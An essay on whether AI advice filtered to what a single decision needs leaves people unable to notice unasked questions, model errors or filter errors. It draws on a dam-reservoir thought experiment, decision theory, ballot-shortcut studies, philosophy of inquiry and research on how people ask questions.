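# Decision-Sufficient Understanding and the Loss of Human Ability to Raise New Questions

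## What it means to explain only what a decision needs

An AI system that advises people usually has far more information than it passes on. It can choose what to pass on by keeping whatever bears on the decision at hand and dropping the rest. This produces a decision-sufficient explanation, which lets a person make that one decision as well as they would with all the available information. It is less clear whether people who get their information this way for months or years still know enough to notice a choice that nobody has put to them, a mistake in the assumptions behind the advice, or a mistake in the selection of facts. Decision theory, the philosophy of explanation, the psychology of attention and research on human oversight of AI systems all bear on this question.

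Suppose a public authority runs a reservoir above a town. Every evening a duty officer decides whether to release water or hold it back. Holding too much before a storm may flood the town, while releasing too much before a dry spell leaves it short of water in August. An AI system takes in rain forecasts, river gauges, demand figures and several hundred other measurements, and each evening it sends the officer half a page with a recommendation and the facts that bear on it. The advice is good, and over the year the town neither floods nor runs short of water.

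The several hundred measurements include readings of seepage through the dam wall, which have risen slowly since spring. The seepage is far too slight to change what the officer should do with the gates tonight, so the half page leaves it out, and nobody at the authority asks about the wall.

The story is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024) applies deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward signal which actions work best, to reservoir operation. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) starts from the fact that AI flood forecasting is already accurate and large-scale, and proposes a method water authorities could use to audit a forecast against established hydrological knowledge before alerting the public. Such an audit needs someone at the authority who has that knowledge. Part of the issue is whether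 the authority will still have such a person after ten years of good half-page explanations.

### Why anyone would want explanations like this

Machines now produce results faster than people can learn them. The clearest example comes from mathematics in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal AI system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release. The average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, which he found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib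 communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The human-readable version is taking longer. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a working guide, written with the help of AI systems, that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. That draft reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Terence Tao had warned of something like this in the summer, when he worried that a scarcity of proofs could give way to an overload (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*).

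Checking is easier in mathematics because a computer can do it too. In most fields, people have to do at least some of it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with researchers who use AI, contrasts the moments an AI system needs to produce an analysis with the work of establishing that the analysis is reliable, which may involve reading the original sources, reproducing a result, and perhaps running an experiment. People cannot judge from the length of an output how much work it will take to check. A long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess, while a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The officer's half page is brief but rests on many assumptions.

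Attention is the other constraint. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care. One account was that staff "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and another was that too much explanation caused more confusion. The sample is small and covers one line of work, but the finding will be familiar to most people who have written instructions for others. One design principle Meske and colleagues draw from the study is that a system should filter information and put what is relevant first.

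They also mocked up a wound-care assistant with two modes, "Help me now" and "Teach me why". Nobody has tested the mock-up on users, but it illustrates the distinction clearly. The reservoir officer has only "Help me now", which a tired officer would probably pick on any single evening anyway.

### Posed decisions, filters and models

Whether to release or hold tonight is a posed decision, meaning that someone has already recognised the choice and put it to the decision-maker. Whether to send an engineer to look at the wall is an unposed decision, an open choice that matters but that nobody has put forward.

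Much research on AI advice deals only with decisions that have already been posed. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticizes work on AI assistance, human control and how people can contest automated verdicts, because much of it assumes that the options are already set. Ji is concerned with careers and other life choices, but one of the paper's observations also applies to reservoirs. AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, as when a family's need becomes a predicted cost or an applicant's merit becomes a score. At the reservoir, the question "how should we look after this dam?" has become "should the gates be open or shut?"

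The relevance filter is the AI system, or the part of one, that decides which facts a person is told. In the story, it sits between the several hundred measurements and the finished half page, which shows the officer no trace of the sorting. The filter need not be a separate component that someone could inspect. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out in *Position* that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, and they worry that this invites uncritical acceptance.

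A filter also has to be built for a particular decision. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) shows this with a small formal example. Alice can tell Bob about either of two causes of the same event, R or D. One decision Bob may be facing depends only on R, and another depends only on D. Which cause Alice should mention depends on which decision Bob faces, and if she thinks the two decisions are equally likely, neither cause is the better choice. So nobody can sort facts into relevant and irrelevant once and for all. The seepage readings are useless for working the gates, so a filter built for that decision will correctly drop them, even though they are very useful for deciding whether to call an engineer.

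A "model" here means a set of assumptions about how a situation works, whether a person holds them or engineers have built them into an AI system. The officer's model is that rain in the hills reaches the lake by morning, and the AI system's model is much more detailed. Broad understanding is knowledge of how a situation works that goes beyond the current decision and helps answer questions nobody has asked yet. It comes in degrees. An officer who once spent a summer with the maintenance crew has more of it than one who has only read the half page.

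### Knowing what to choose and knowing why

A person can know what to choose without knowing why it is the right choice. The Riemann proof is an extreme example. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Anyone can now rely on the theorem, and for many purposes that is enough. In September, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) had raised the question of whether people would increasingly be able to verify machine discoveries before they understood them. People verified this proof, at least, before they understood why the theorem is true.

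Philosophers commonly distinguish knowledge from understanding. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives its reasons. People could acquire knowledge from its testimony just by believing it. On the account they adopt, a person has to achieve understanding through their own grasp of the matter, and shows it by being able to explain, predict and contest claims.

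The half page is better than the oracle because it gives reasons. The officer reads that the lake is low and that no heavy rain is due before Thursday, so holding is safe. This explains tonight's decision, but the officer may still be unable to say what would happen if the rain fell on frozen ground, one of the gates jammed halfway, or the town doubled in size. Working through cases like these requires some picture of how rain, ground, lake and gates affect one another. An officer who knows only tonight's reasons may not have that picture, and making tonight's choice will not reveal that it is missing.

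Even the half page is useful only to a reader with some background knowledge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) considers an agent who has no information about how the measured features or the AI system's predictions relate to the true state of the world. This agent cannot judge the prediction or the explanation. An explanation could help only by stating the missing information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A short explanation therefore depends partly on knowledge it does not teach.

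### Three things the officer may not notice

In the dam wall example, the advice was sound because the filter correctly selected the information relevant to the gates. The filter did not cover the decision about the engineer because nobody had posed it. A more precise filter of the same kind would omit the seepage readings just as reliably.

A model error is a false assumption behind the advice. Suppose the AI system uses a thirty-year-old survey to convert the lake's water level into a volume. Silt has settled on the bottom since then, so the lake has less room for floodwater than the system calculates. Every figure on the half page still follows correctly from the measurements and the outdated survey.

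In a filter error, the AI system misjudges which facts are relevant and leaves out one that belonged on the half page. Suppose a crew is repairing a bridge downstream and has put its scaffolding in the riverbed. The AI system received the notice of the works but classed it with road traffic and left it out. On an evening when the officer plans to open the gates, that notice is the most important fact available. The AI system's picture of the river may still be perfectly accurate, because the mistake was about what the notice was relevant to.

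All three can persist through a long run of good decisions, even when everyone is careful. The officer has two options, and many different conditions call for the same one. With the lake half empty and a dry week ahead, "hold" is right whether or not there is silt on the bottom or people in the riverbed. The old survey and a new one would lead to different advice only when the lake is nearly full and a big storm is coming. Most evenings are not like that, so a record of good evenings consists mostly of ones when the errors made no difference. The record also covers only the choices somebody made, so it leaves out any inspection that nobody thought to order.

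Checking the half page more carefully would not help much either. An officer who traced every item to its source would find the lake level correctly measured and the forecast correctly copied. The problem is an assumption the half page does not state and facts it omits.

A well-run authority does not depend on its duty officer to think of the wall, because it employs a dam engineer and has an inspection calendar. This works for the wall because somebody who understood dams foresaw the question years ago and scheduled it to come up every spring, whatever the half page contains. It helps less with questions that nobody foresaw, and it moves the need for broad understanding from the officer to the engineer without removing it. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point in reply to the objection that scientists have always relied on knowledge they do not personally have. They argue that when one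 person stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to another person, whom others could question. An AI system, however, can take over a task without any human holding the understanding it displaces. They fear that a society in that position could no longer recognise its own mistakes and would gradually cede control to the systems it relies on. For the reservoir, then, it may be enough that somebody at the authority could think of the wall and has a reason to, even if this officer could not.

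Part of the problem is conceptual. Information is sufficient only for a given decision, and it is not obvious whether or how it helps a person think of a different one. Settling that requires knowing what a person needs in order to ask a new question. The rest of the problem is empirical, and concerns how people's questions and background knowledge change when an AI system has been selecting their facts for a long time. An officer who received all several hundred measurements every evening might also miss the seepage in such a long report. A fair comparison is therefore between how often the officer misses it with the half page and how often the same officer would miss it if the same twenty minutes were used another way.

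## What such an explanation keeps, what it drops, and the case for it

An example with invented numbers shows what the half page can safely leave out. Suppose the chance of heavy rain on a given night is 0.3. Releasing water causes a loss of 10 whatever the weather, because the town could have used that water. Holding it causes a loss of 100 if heavy rain comes and no loss otherwise.

Releasing water costs 10, and not releasing it costs 30 on average (0.3 × 100), so an officer who knows nothing about tonight's weather releases water every evening. An officer with a reliable forecast releases it only when heavy rain is coming, which lowers the average cost to 3 (0.3 × 10). The forecast therefore saves an average of 7 an evening. Having all several hundred measurements would not lower the cost further, so the rest have no value for working the gates.

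### Sufficient for one decision

Formally, an explanation sorts the possible states of the world into groups, and the officer learns which group tonight belongs to. The forecast makes two groups: states with heavy rain and states without. An explanation is sufficient for a decision if the best expected payoff given the group equals the best expected payoff given the full state. Write s for the state, g(s) for its group, a for an action and u(a, s) for the payoff. The condition, averaged over all the states that might occur, is

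E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | g(s)] ] = E[ maxₐ u(a, s) ]

The left side is the average payoff of someone who picks the best action for each group, and the right side is the average payoff of someone who knows everything. If costs count as negative payoffs, both sides equal −3 with the forecast. With no information there is only one group, so the left side is −10 and the condition fails.

In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) give a definition of this kind for people who limit what they pay attention to. In their framework, a person faces a decision repeatedly and notices only a simplified version of the past data. This way of attending is sufficient if the person expects to do no worse with it than with any other. The person bases this expectation on their own model, which may be wrong. When an AI system does the sorting, the expectation is based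 on the system's model, so its half page is sufficient only if the 0.3, the 10 and the 100 are close enough to the truth.

The condition also determines how short an explanation can get. If we sort the states by which action is best, we get a "release" group and a "hold" group, and knowing the group leads to as good a decision as knowing the exact state. Merging the groups would force the same action on both, which would be wrong for one of them. So the smallest sufficient explanation is the recommendation itself, "release" or "hold". Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove a general version, in which one minimal way of attending is to notice only which actions are currently best, and they show that a person who attends this way can keep a false model indefinitely.

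There can be more than one smallest explanation. Their example is a patient who believes that all doctors give the same advice for the same symptoms. Listening to any one doctor then looks sufficient, and the patient has no reason to prefer one over another. If the doctors disagree, the patient's long-run beliefs will depend on a choice that seemed not to matter.

The officer's half page is longer than the minimum because it gives reasons as well as a recommendation, which the definition allows but does not require. To an officer who knows the costs, "heavy rain is coming" and "release" carry the same information about what to do tonight. The reason may help the officer trust the advice or argue with it, but including it does not improve the score of a filter judged only on the quality of tonight's choice.

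### Where the wall drops out

Now suppose the wall has a crack with probability 0.05, independently of the rain, and an untreated crack causes a loss of 200. There are then four possible states.

| State of the world | Probability | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, cracked wall | 0.015 | 210 | 300 |
| Heavy rain, sound wall | 0.285 | 10 | 100 |
| No heavy rain, cracked wall | 0.035 | 210 | 200 |
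| No heavy rain, sound wall | 0.665 | 10 | 0 |

A crack adds 200 to both costs, so it never changes which is lower. It adds an expected loss of 10 to the authority's total. That total becomes 20 with no information, 13 with the forecast and 13 with all the information, so the forecast is still worth 7 and the seepage readings are still worth nothing.

The numbers leave out any effect of the water level on the wall. A full lake presses harder on a real dam, so a bad enough crack would eventually affect the choice about the gates. On a dry evening holding is better than releasing by 10, so the half page would mention the wall only once holding put more than an extra 10 at risk, and by then the crack might be well advanced.

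Inspecting and repairing the wall costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 10, a net saving of 8. The authority gets that saving only if somebody considers inspecting the wall. That person would not need the seepage readings to decide, since the work costs less than the expected loss. Perfect readings would let the authority pay only when there was a crack, which would cut the average cost from 2 to 0.1. Considering an inspection is therefore worth 8, and the readings add another 1.9, but only for someone already considering an inspection.

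This makes it awkward to decide what to tell people by calculating the value of information. The usual calculation starts from a list of options and measures how much better a person would choose among them after learning a fact. If "send an engineer" is not on the list, the calculation correctly assigns zero value to learning about the seepage. It cannot count the chance that a line about seepage would make the officer think of sending an engineer.

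### Sufficient for every decision

An obvious fix is to build the filter for more decisions. Somebody would then have to list those decisions, which is a bigger obstacle than the added length. To cover both the gates and the wall, the filter has to keep all four states in the table apart, because each calls for a different pair of actions. But the half page needs only one more line, which recommends for or against an inspection. Ten separate yes-or-no decisions could require as many as 1,024 groups (two to the tenth power), and ten lines would still be enough to identify the right one.

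An explanation can be sufficient for every decision about the same facts, including decisions nobody has listed, only if it leaves nothing out. If it grouped together two states that differ even trivially, someone could offer the officer a bet on which of them is the actual one, and the explanation would not help with the bet. Only the full state suffices for all possible decisions, and in practice that means sending the officer more than anyone has time to read. Any usable explanation therefore leaves out something that would matter to some decision, and a designer can only choose which decisions to protect.

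Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. A learning program often faces too many states to treat each one separately, so its designers group states together, which is called state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five ways of grouping. The most detailed keeps enough information to predict the reward for each action and which group will come next. The coarsest keeps only the best action, and corresponds to a half page that contains just the recommendation.

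A robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, with its charger in the cell at the east end. The best move from every other cell is "east", so the coarsest summary can treat those nine cells as one. If the charger is moved to the middle, the robot needs to know whether it is east or west of the charger, and the summary no longer contains that information. Someone who had only seen the robot reach the old charger every time could not have predicted this problem. A more detailed summary that kept the distance to the east end would still have worked after the move.

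But even the most detailed of the five kinds is tied to the reward its designers chose, so it can merge states whose differences never affect that reward. If they rewarded a program only for managing water, and the wall had no effect on that, the summary could leave out the wall and still predict the water perfectly. Li, Walsh and Littman also explain that a program that learns or plans with the coarsest kind of summary can settle on a bad policy, even though the summary can represent the best one. A summary can therefore preserve the right answer without preserving what someone would need to work it out.

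### The case for telling people less

Decision-sufficient explanations can still be a good idea. In the example, the forecast is enough to get the whole available saving on the gates, and the officer would spend an evening reading the remaining measurements without making a better choice. People also manage with very little information in much of ordinary life, and some of the best evidence for this comes from an election.

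In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing car insurance initiatives. Rates were high and rising fast, and the legislature was deadlocked. The insurance industry proposed Proposition 104, a no-fault scheme. The state's trial lawyers backed Proposition 100, the dissident insurer Harry Miller sponsored 101, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed 103. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Few voters can have read all five texts carefully.

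In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters to find out whether this mattered. The survey tested whether they knew what the measures would do, such as which would introduce no-fault insurance or limit lawyers' fees, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Lupia then compared the votes of people who scored well on the details with those of people who scored badly, separating voters who knew the industry's position from those who did not.

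Voters who knew few details but knew where the industry stood voted almost exactly like the well-informed, with a gap of under 2.5 percentage points on all five measures. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position were much further from the well-informed, by about 8 points on Proposition 101 and 49 on Proposition 103. The scoring gave credit for some answers that voters had left blank. Stricter scoring widens the small gaps somewhat, but the general pattern holds.

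So knowing one fact about who wanted what mostly replaced knowing a long list of provisions. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) states the standard behind this result. Competence is always competence at some task, here a choice between two options, and voters are competent if they make the same choice they would have made with more information. This standard is very close to the definition of a decision-sufficient explanation. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins defended the general principle that reasoned choice does not need full information; "it requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions" (quoted in Newswise, 1998). They point out that people already choose this way outside politics, for instance when they take medicines.

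Lupia and McCubbins thought that advice would suffice only under certain conditions. In their basic model, a speaker tells a listener that one option is better or worse, and may be lying. The listener is unsure whether they want the same thing and whether the speaker knows anything useful. The speaker can give informative advice that the listener believes only if the listener puts the chance of common interests above one half and the chance that the speaker is informed above zero. Penalties for lying, or a chance that someone will check the claim, can stand in for common interests. They tested this in laboratory experiments in which volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with help from an adviser whom the experimenters sometimes paid for the volunteer's success and sometimes for the volunteer's failure. Lupia reports that people could choose competently without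 the details in a range of such settings. But a listener who starts with little information also has to judge the speaker correctly. For the reservoir officer, this means correctly judging when the AI system is reliable.

### How far the evidence goes

Lupia's exit poll compared different people, using the well-informed voters to estimate how everyone else would have voted with more information. This assumes that the well-informed voted well, and Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins object in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* that Lupia never tested that assumption. In November 2008 they questioned 1,002 San Diego voters about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether voters favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if electricity rates went up. Later they asked voters how they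 had voted, what the measure would do, and whether the energy companies had supported or opposed it.

As in Lupia's study, knowing the companies' position was about as good as knowing the facts, but neither made people more likely to vote in line with their stated preference. Overall, 26.4% voted against that preference. Among those who favoured more renewable power, 35.7% voted no, while 12.5% of those who opposed it voted yes. Some of the no votes may have been sensible, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, because a person can want renewable power and think Proposition 7 a bad way to get it. If so, their measure of a mistaken vote is too crude to tell whether information helped.

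People do not always use an endorsement, either. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, ran fifteen tests of whether an endorsement affected votes on three ballot measures in North Carolina and California. It did in seven, sometimes changing the probability of a given vote by as much as 50%. They mainly criticize the many scholars who turned Lupia's result into a general rule, since Lupia had been careful about its conditions. These findings weaken the claim that voters routinely get by on endorsements. They do less to weaken the case for the half page, which puts a recommendation directly in front of someone whose job is to read it.

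People's use of machines provides another argument for limited information. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) observe that very few people know how the telephone system works, yet almost everybody can use it, even to dial overseas. They write that for using a telephone, such knowledge "seems to be essentially irrelevant". They also describe an opposing strong intuition, that knowing how a device works must be valuable, and mention that people who learned word processors from purely practical manuals made many errors that seemed to come from not knowing how the systems worked. They propose that such knowledge helps only when people can infer from it what to do, and that even quite superficial knowledge can help. They tested this proposal on an unfamiliar control panel. On this view, an officer needs to know how rain reaches the lake but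 does not need to know the physics of clouds.

In both the telephone and ballot examples, someone had also already settled what the choice was. A caller decides whom to ring and leaves the question of whether the exchange needs replacing to the company's engineers. A Californian voter in 1988 had five measures to accept or reject. The Los Angeles Times' *FINAL ELECTION VOTE RETURNS* show that only Proposition 103 passed, with 51.1%. Knowing the industry's position could help a voter choose between yes and no on Proposition 103, but it could not help much in judging whether all five measures had missed the real reason for high premiums, or what a sixth should have contained. Lupia's survey did not cover those questions and had no reason to, because the voters' task was to decide on the measures on the ballot.

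However, someone had to think of those measures. California lets citizens propose laws, so in principle any voter could have drafted another one. In practice insurers, lawyers and consumer advocates did the drafting, and they presumably knew far more about car insurance than voters who relied on an endorsement. Lupia compares voters with legislators, who divide the work in a similar way. Most legislators rely on shortcuts for most bills and delegate both fact-finding and control of the agenda to committees, which in turn rely on civil servants and experts. A legislator can vote competently with little information partly because other people know enough to decide what should come to a vote.

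The reservoir officer can also work from half a page, as long as the dam engineer fills the committee's role. The evidence from ballots and telephones supports giving brief explanations to people who choose among options that others have set, but it gives no reason to think that the people who set the options could manage with equally brief ones.

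## What a person must know before they can ask a question

Before anyone at the reservoir can propose an inspection, somebody has to wonder whether the dam's wall is sound. That person cannot already know the answer, but they need to know at least that the dam has a wall and that walls can fail.

In the *Meno*, Plato poses a puzzle that seems to make inquiry impossible. People cannot inquire into what they already know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they would not know what to look for. The usual modern reply is that people can know part of a subject, and that this can be enough to start from. *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* (Willard-Kyle, 2023) distinguishes a demanding and a modest reading of the puzzle's second half. The puzzle is serious on the demanding reading, which requires a person to already know the answer or the nature of the thing they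 are asking about. On the modest reading, they only need to be able to say what they want to find out.

Even the modest reading excludes some people. An officer who is unsure whether the wall leaks can say what they want to find out, but one who has never thought of a leak cannot. The second officer has what is called unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than being uncertain about it.

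### Knowing that a question has an answer

Willard-Kyle argues that a person should wonder about a question only if they know it has a true answer but don't know what that answer is. Part of the evidence is that "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?" sounds odd, because asking when the party is assumes that there is one. People can also show off their knowledge by asking questions, which would be hard to explain if asking required only ignorance. For example, a tourist who asks whether the guide means Grover Cleveland's first or second term shows everyone that they know Cleveland had two separate terms.

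Another of Willard-Kyle's examples applies to the half page. Suppose someone has no idea how big the four inner planets are and wonders whether Earth or Mars is the largest. The answer is Earth, but this person had no right to assume it was one of those two, because for all they knew it was Venus. They should have asked about all four planets, which required knowing that Mercury and Venus exist. The question "What should we do about the dam tonight, release water or hold it?" also offers two answers. An officer needs to know what else an authority can do about a dam to suspect that options are missing.

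In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo objects that Willard-Kyle's rule is too strict. Falbo imagines Gertrude, who wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. He never did, so the question has no true answer and the rule forbids asking it. Yet if Gertrude has strong but misleading evidence that he quit, she may find out that he didn't by looking into his reasons. Falbo would allow an inquiry unless it is rational to be sure that the inquiry will not improve what the person knows or understands. Willard-Kyle agrees that questions with false assumptions can lead to discoveries, but compares them to mistakes, which people can learn from without trying to make them.

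Falbo's rule suits the reservoir better. An engineer who tries to find out why the left side of the wall is leaking, and discovers that the leak is on the right, has still found the leak. But both rules cover when people are permitted to inquire, not when they are able to. Gertrude had to have Russell and his smoking in mind to ask even her mistaken question. Falbo's rule would permit an officer to ask a confused question about the wall, but it doesn't help an officer who never thinks of a question.

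People can also ask a question when they cannot yet conceive of the right answer. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger considered such questions in the essays collected in *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992). People could ask why the Sun shines, for example, long before anyone had the idea of nuclear fusion. Asking therefore requires much less knowledge than answering. The officer could ask why seepage has risen since spring without knowing anything about how water gets through a dam. They would only need to know that it had risen, or have some reason to check.

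### Sixty students and a text editor

Psychologists have tested whether people need some knowledge before they ask questions. *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978; published as a journal article in 1979) was prompted by a seminar on computer techniques for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, and experienced programmers eventually dominated the discussion. Miyake and Norman proposed that people ask the most questions when material is a little beyond what they know, because people who know much less have no framework for forming questions and people who know much more have no gaps to fill.

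The experiment involved 60 undergraduates with no knowledge of computers or text editors, in four groups of 15. Two groups first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a text editor, while the other two had no training. Each student then read one of two manuals for a different editor, called NED. They read one or two sentences at a time and said their thoughts and questions aloud, but the experimenter never answered. The easy manual used plain language and gave concrete examples first. The hard one was written for experienced readers and began with abstract explanations.

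The main measure was how many concepts a student wanted clarified, not counting repeated or rephrased questions. Miyake and Norman also counted hypotheses, meaning questions that included a guess at the answer, such as "Is NED a person?"

| Group | Questions about a practice game | Concepts asked about | Concepts, adjusted for talkativeness | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy manual | 4.7 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
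| Trained, easy manual | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Novice, hard manual | 7.2 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Trained, hard manual | 5.5 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The adjustment accounts for some people saying much more aloud than others. Before reading the manual, every student learned an African board game, Owari, from deliberately obscure instructions. All were new to the game, so Miyake and Norman treated differences in how much they asked about it as differences in talkativeness. Each extra question about the game went with about 1.7 extra questions about the manual. They therefore divided each student's score by 1.7 times the number of questions that student had asked about the game, or by 8.5 for a student who had asked five.

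With or without the adjustment, training greatly reduced questions about the easy manual but not about the hard one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. With the hard manual, trained students asked about 2.8 more concepts than novices, but individual scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 7.6 in both groups) that a gap of this size would often arise by chance. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment, but hypotheses on the hard manual showed no reliable difference even then. Novices also asked about a dozen concepts, so their lack of training did not prevent them from asking questions.

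The half page is more like the easy manual. Novices asked plenty of questions about that manual, but these were requests to clarify what it said. Miyake and Norman did not count questions about what it left out, so the study does not show whether novices would have noticed an omission. A new officer might ask what "inflow" means on the half page without wondering whether anyone is watching the wall. An officer who has read several hundred half pages is no longer puzzled by anything on them, whatever they omit, and is closer to the trained students with the easy manual, who asked the fewest questions of all.

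### Better questions rather than more of them

A later literature review, van der Meij's *Student Questioning* (1994), reported that people with less knowledge asked more questions in nine out of ten studies. That agrees with the easy-manual result, and perhaps most of those studies also used material that beginners could follow. Either way, the number of questions people ask is a poor sign of how much they understand, since people also ask questions when they know little.

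Knowledge has a more consistent effect on what people ask about. The review describes an experiment by August Flammer and colleagues, who let people ask for whatever information they needed before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more about how to organize the task and what the mousse should be like. Several other studies found a similar effect.

*Question asking* (van der Meij, 1990) reports an earlier experiment in which fifth-graders worked out the meanings of words and could ask either a global or a specific question. When the children had to write their own questions instead of choosing ready-made ones, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. Knowing that they did not know a word was not enough for them to know what to ask. The children asked much more when they first had to give a provisional answer, possibly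 because this made them check their own understanding.

Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, argue that the questions people ask can reveal learning that ordinary tests miss. They describe a study in which fifth-graders and college students planned how to protect bald eagles. Neither group produced a good plan, but their questions differed. The fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports them. The college students probably drew these questions from general biology, since they knew too little about eagles to make a good plan. Judging the plans alone would suggest that they had gained little from their extra schooling.

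Most of this work looked at people on one occasion. *The Role of Knowledge in Inquiry* points out that there is little research on how people's questions change as they learn, and tries to fill that gap. Dolan (2026), in *Asking complex questions improves creative project scores*, reports on a study in which students asked more complex questions about a subject as they learned more about it. Those who asked such questions did better on open-ended projects but tended to do worse on multiple-choice exams, which consist entirely of posed decisions. If the finding holds elsewhere, an authority that tested its officers only on release-or-hold problems might rank the better questioners lower.

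Graesser and Person also summarize direct evidence that students have trouble identifying gaps in their own knowledge unless they know the subject well. Students struggle to spot contradictions, to recognize that a problem lacks the data needed to solve it, and to tell necessary information from superfluous information. A relevance filter separates necessary from superfluous information for the officer, who would need the same skill to notice that the filter had done it badly.

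### Ten procedures on a control panel

None of these studies separates knowing what to do from knowing how something works. Kieras and Bovair separated the two in an experiment with an unfamiliar control panel. Forty people learned ten procedures for making a light flash, two for normal use and eight for malfunctions. Half learned only the steps. The other half first learned a model of the device, borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a spaceship's phasers. Power went from the ship to a booster, then to two stores of energy, either of which could supply the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the model before starting the procedures.

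The people who had first learned the model then learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others. This saved them about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, but learning the model had taken 19, so their total training took longer. Over three later tests, they followed a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. After a week, the figures were 78% and 71%.

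Kieras and Bovair had also made four of the procedures needlessly long. For instance, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, the phasers could not fire, so the remaining steps were pointless. After a week, people with the model took the available shortcuts 48% of the time, and people without it 16%. Nobody told them at that test to look for a quicker way, so this comes close to noticing a decision that nobody had posed. However, the experimenters had asked them to look for shortcuts a week earlier, so the idea was not entirely their own. When the experimenters first made that request, accuracy fell from 70% to 60% among people without the model and hardly changed among people with it.

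A second experiment asked ten people to work out the procedures themselves. The five with the model needed about 9 actions per malfunction on their first run, and the five without it needed about 23. By their last run both groups needed about 8, so trial and error eventually worked as well as having the model. But people with the model explained the malfunctions by saying things like "main accumulator not getting power from booster", while people without it blamed the buttons and switches, and some suspected the experimenter of tricking them. Kieras and Bovair remark that, for this second group, it was as if the device had no internal parts. An officer who knows the reservoir only from the half page might similarly look for the cause of any trouble among the things the half page mentions.

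Having a model sometimes made people do worse. They were more likely than people without one to decide, without pressing the button to find out, that the phasers could not fire, even when pressing it would have worked. In one malfunction, the lights showed that the phasers themselves were broken, so trying the second energy store could not help. 80% of people with the model still tried it, compared with 90% of those without.

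These results fit Kieras and Bovair's initial proposal, and the two conclude that a model's relevance to what people have to do matters more than its depth. Their own model was fictional and never explained how a booster works, but it was useful because people could learn from it which parts depended on which. Such a model may add nothing if someone has practised a procedure thoroughly or the device is very simple. Kieras and Bovair expect it to help most when people have to find faults, deal with a new device or use a familiar one for a new goal.

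Their experiments tested malfunctions and shortcuts, but the goal was always to make the same light flash. They count knowledge as relevant if it explains how to achieve the user's goals. A trainer who applied this standard to working the gates would teach officers about the rain, the river and the gates, but not the wall. The result supports teaching people a simple model, but the trainer can't use it to decide how much of the reservoir that model should cover.

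### Expectations and links

Two parts of broad understanding seem to matter most in these experiments. The first is an expectation that could prove wrong. Van der Meij's review describes questioning as starting from perplexity, often when new information conflicts with something a person already believes. A person who sees the booster's light stay off has no reason to find this odd unless they expected it to come on. The second is knowing how parts are connected. Someone who knows that the booster feeds both energy stores can tell that switching stores will not help, and someone who knows that animals depend on habitats can move from a question about eagles to one about rivers and forests.

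An officer at the dam might expect seepage to stay about the same as long as the lake level does. The rise since spring would then surprise an officer who saw the readings, but the half page leaves them out. Links can help even without the readings. An officer who knows that the lake presses on the wall can get from "hold the water" to "can the wall take it?" without a prompt from the half page. Van der Meij notes that the few studies on the subject suggest that people ask deeper questions when prompted by their own reflections than by a textbook or teacher.

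Neither part requires an engineer's knowledge. A summer with the maintenance crew might be enough to learn that the lake presses on the wall and that the crew watches the seepage. The officer would still have to think of this during an evening spent deciding what to do with the gates, when it is easy to think only about that decision.

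## How attention to one decision hides others

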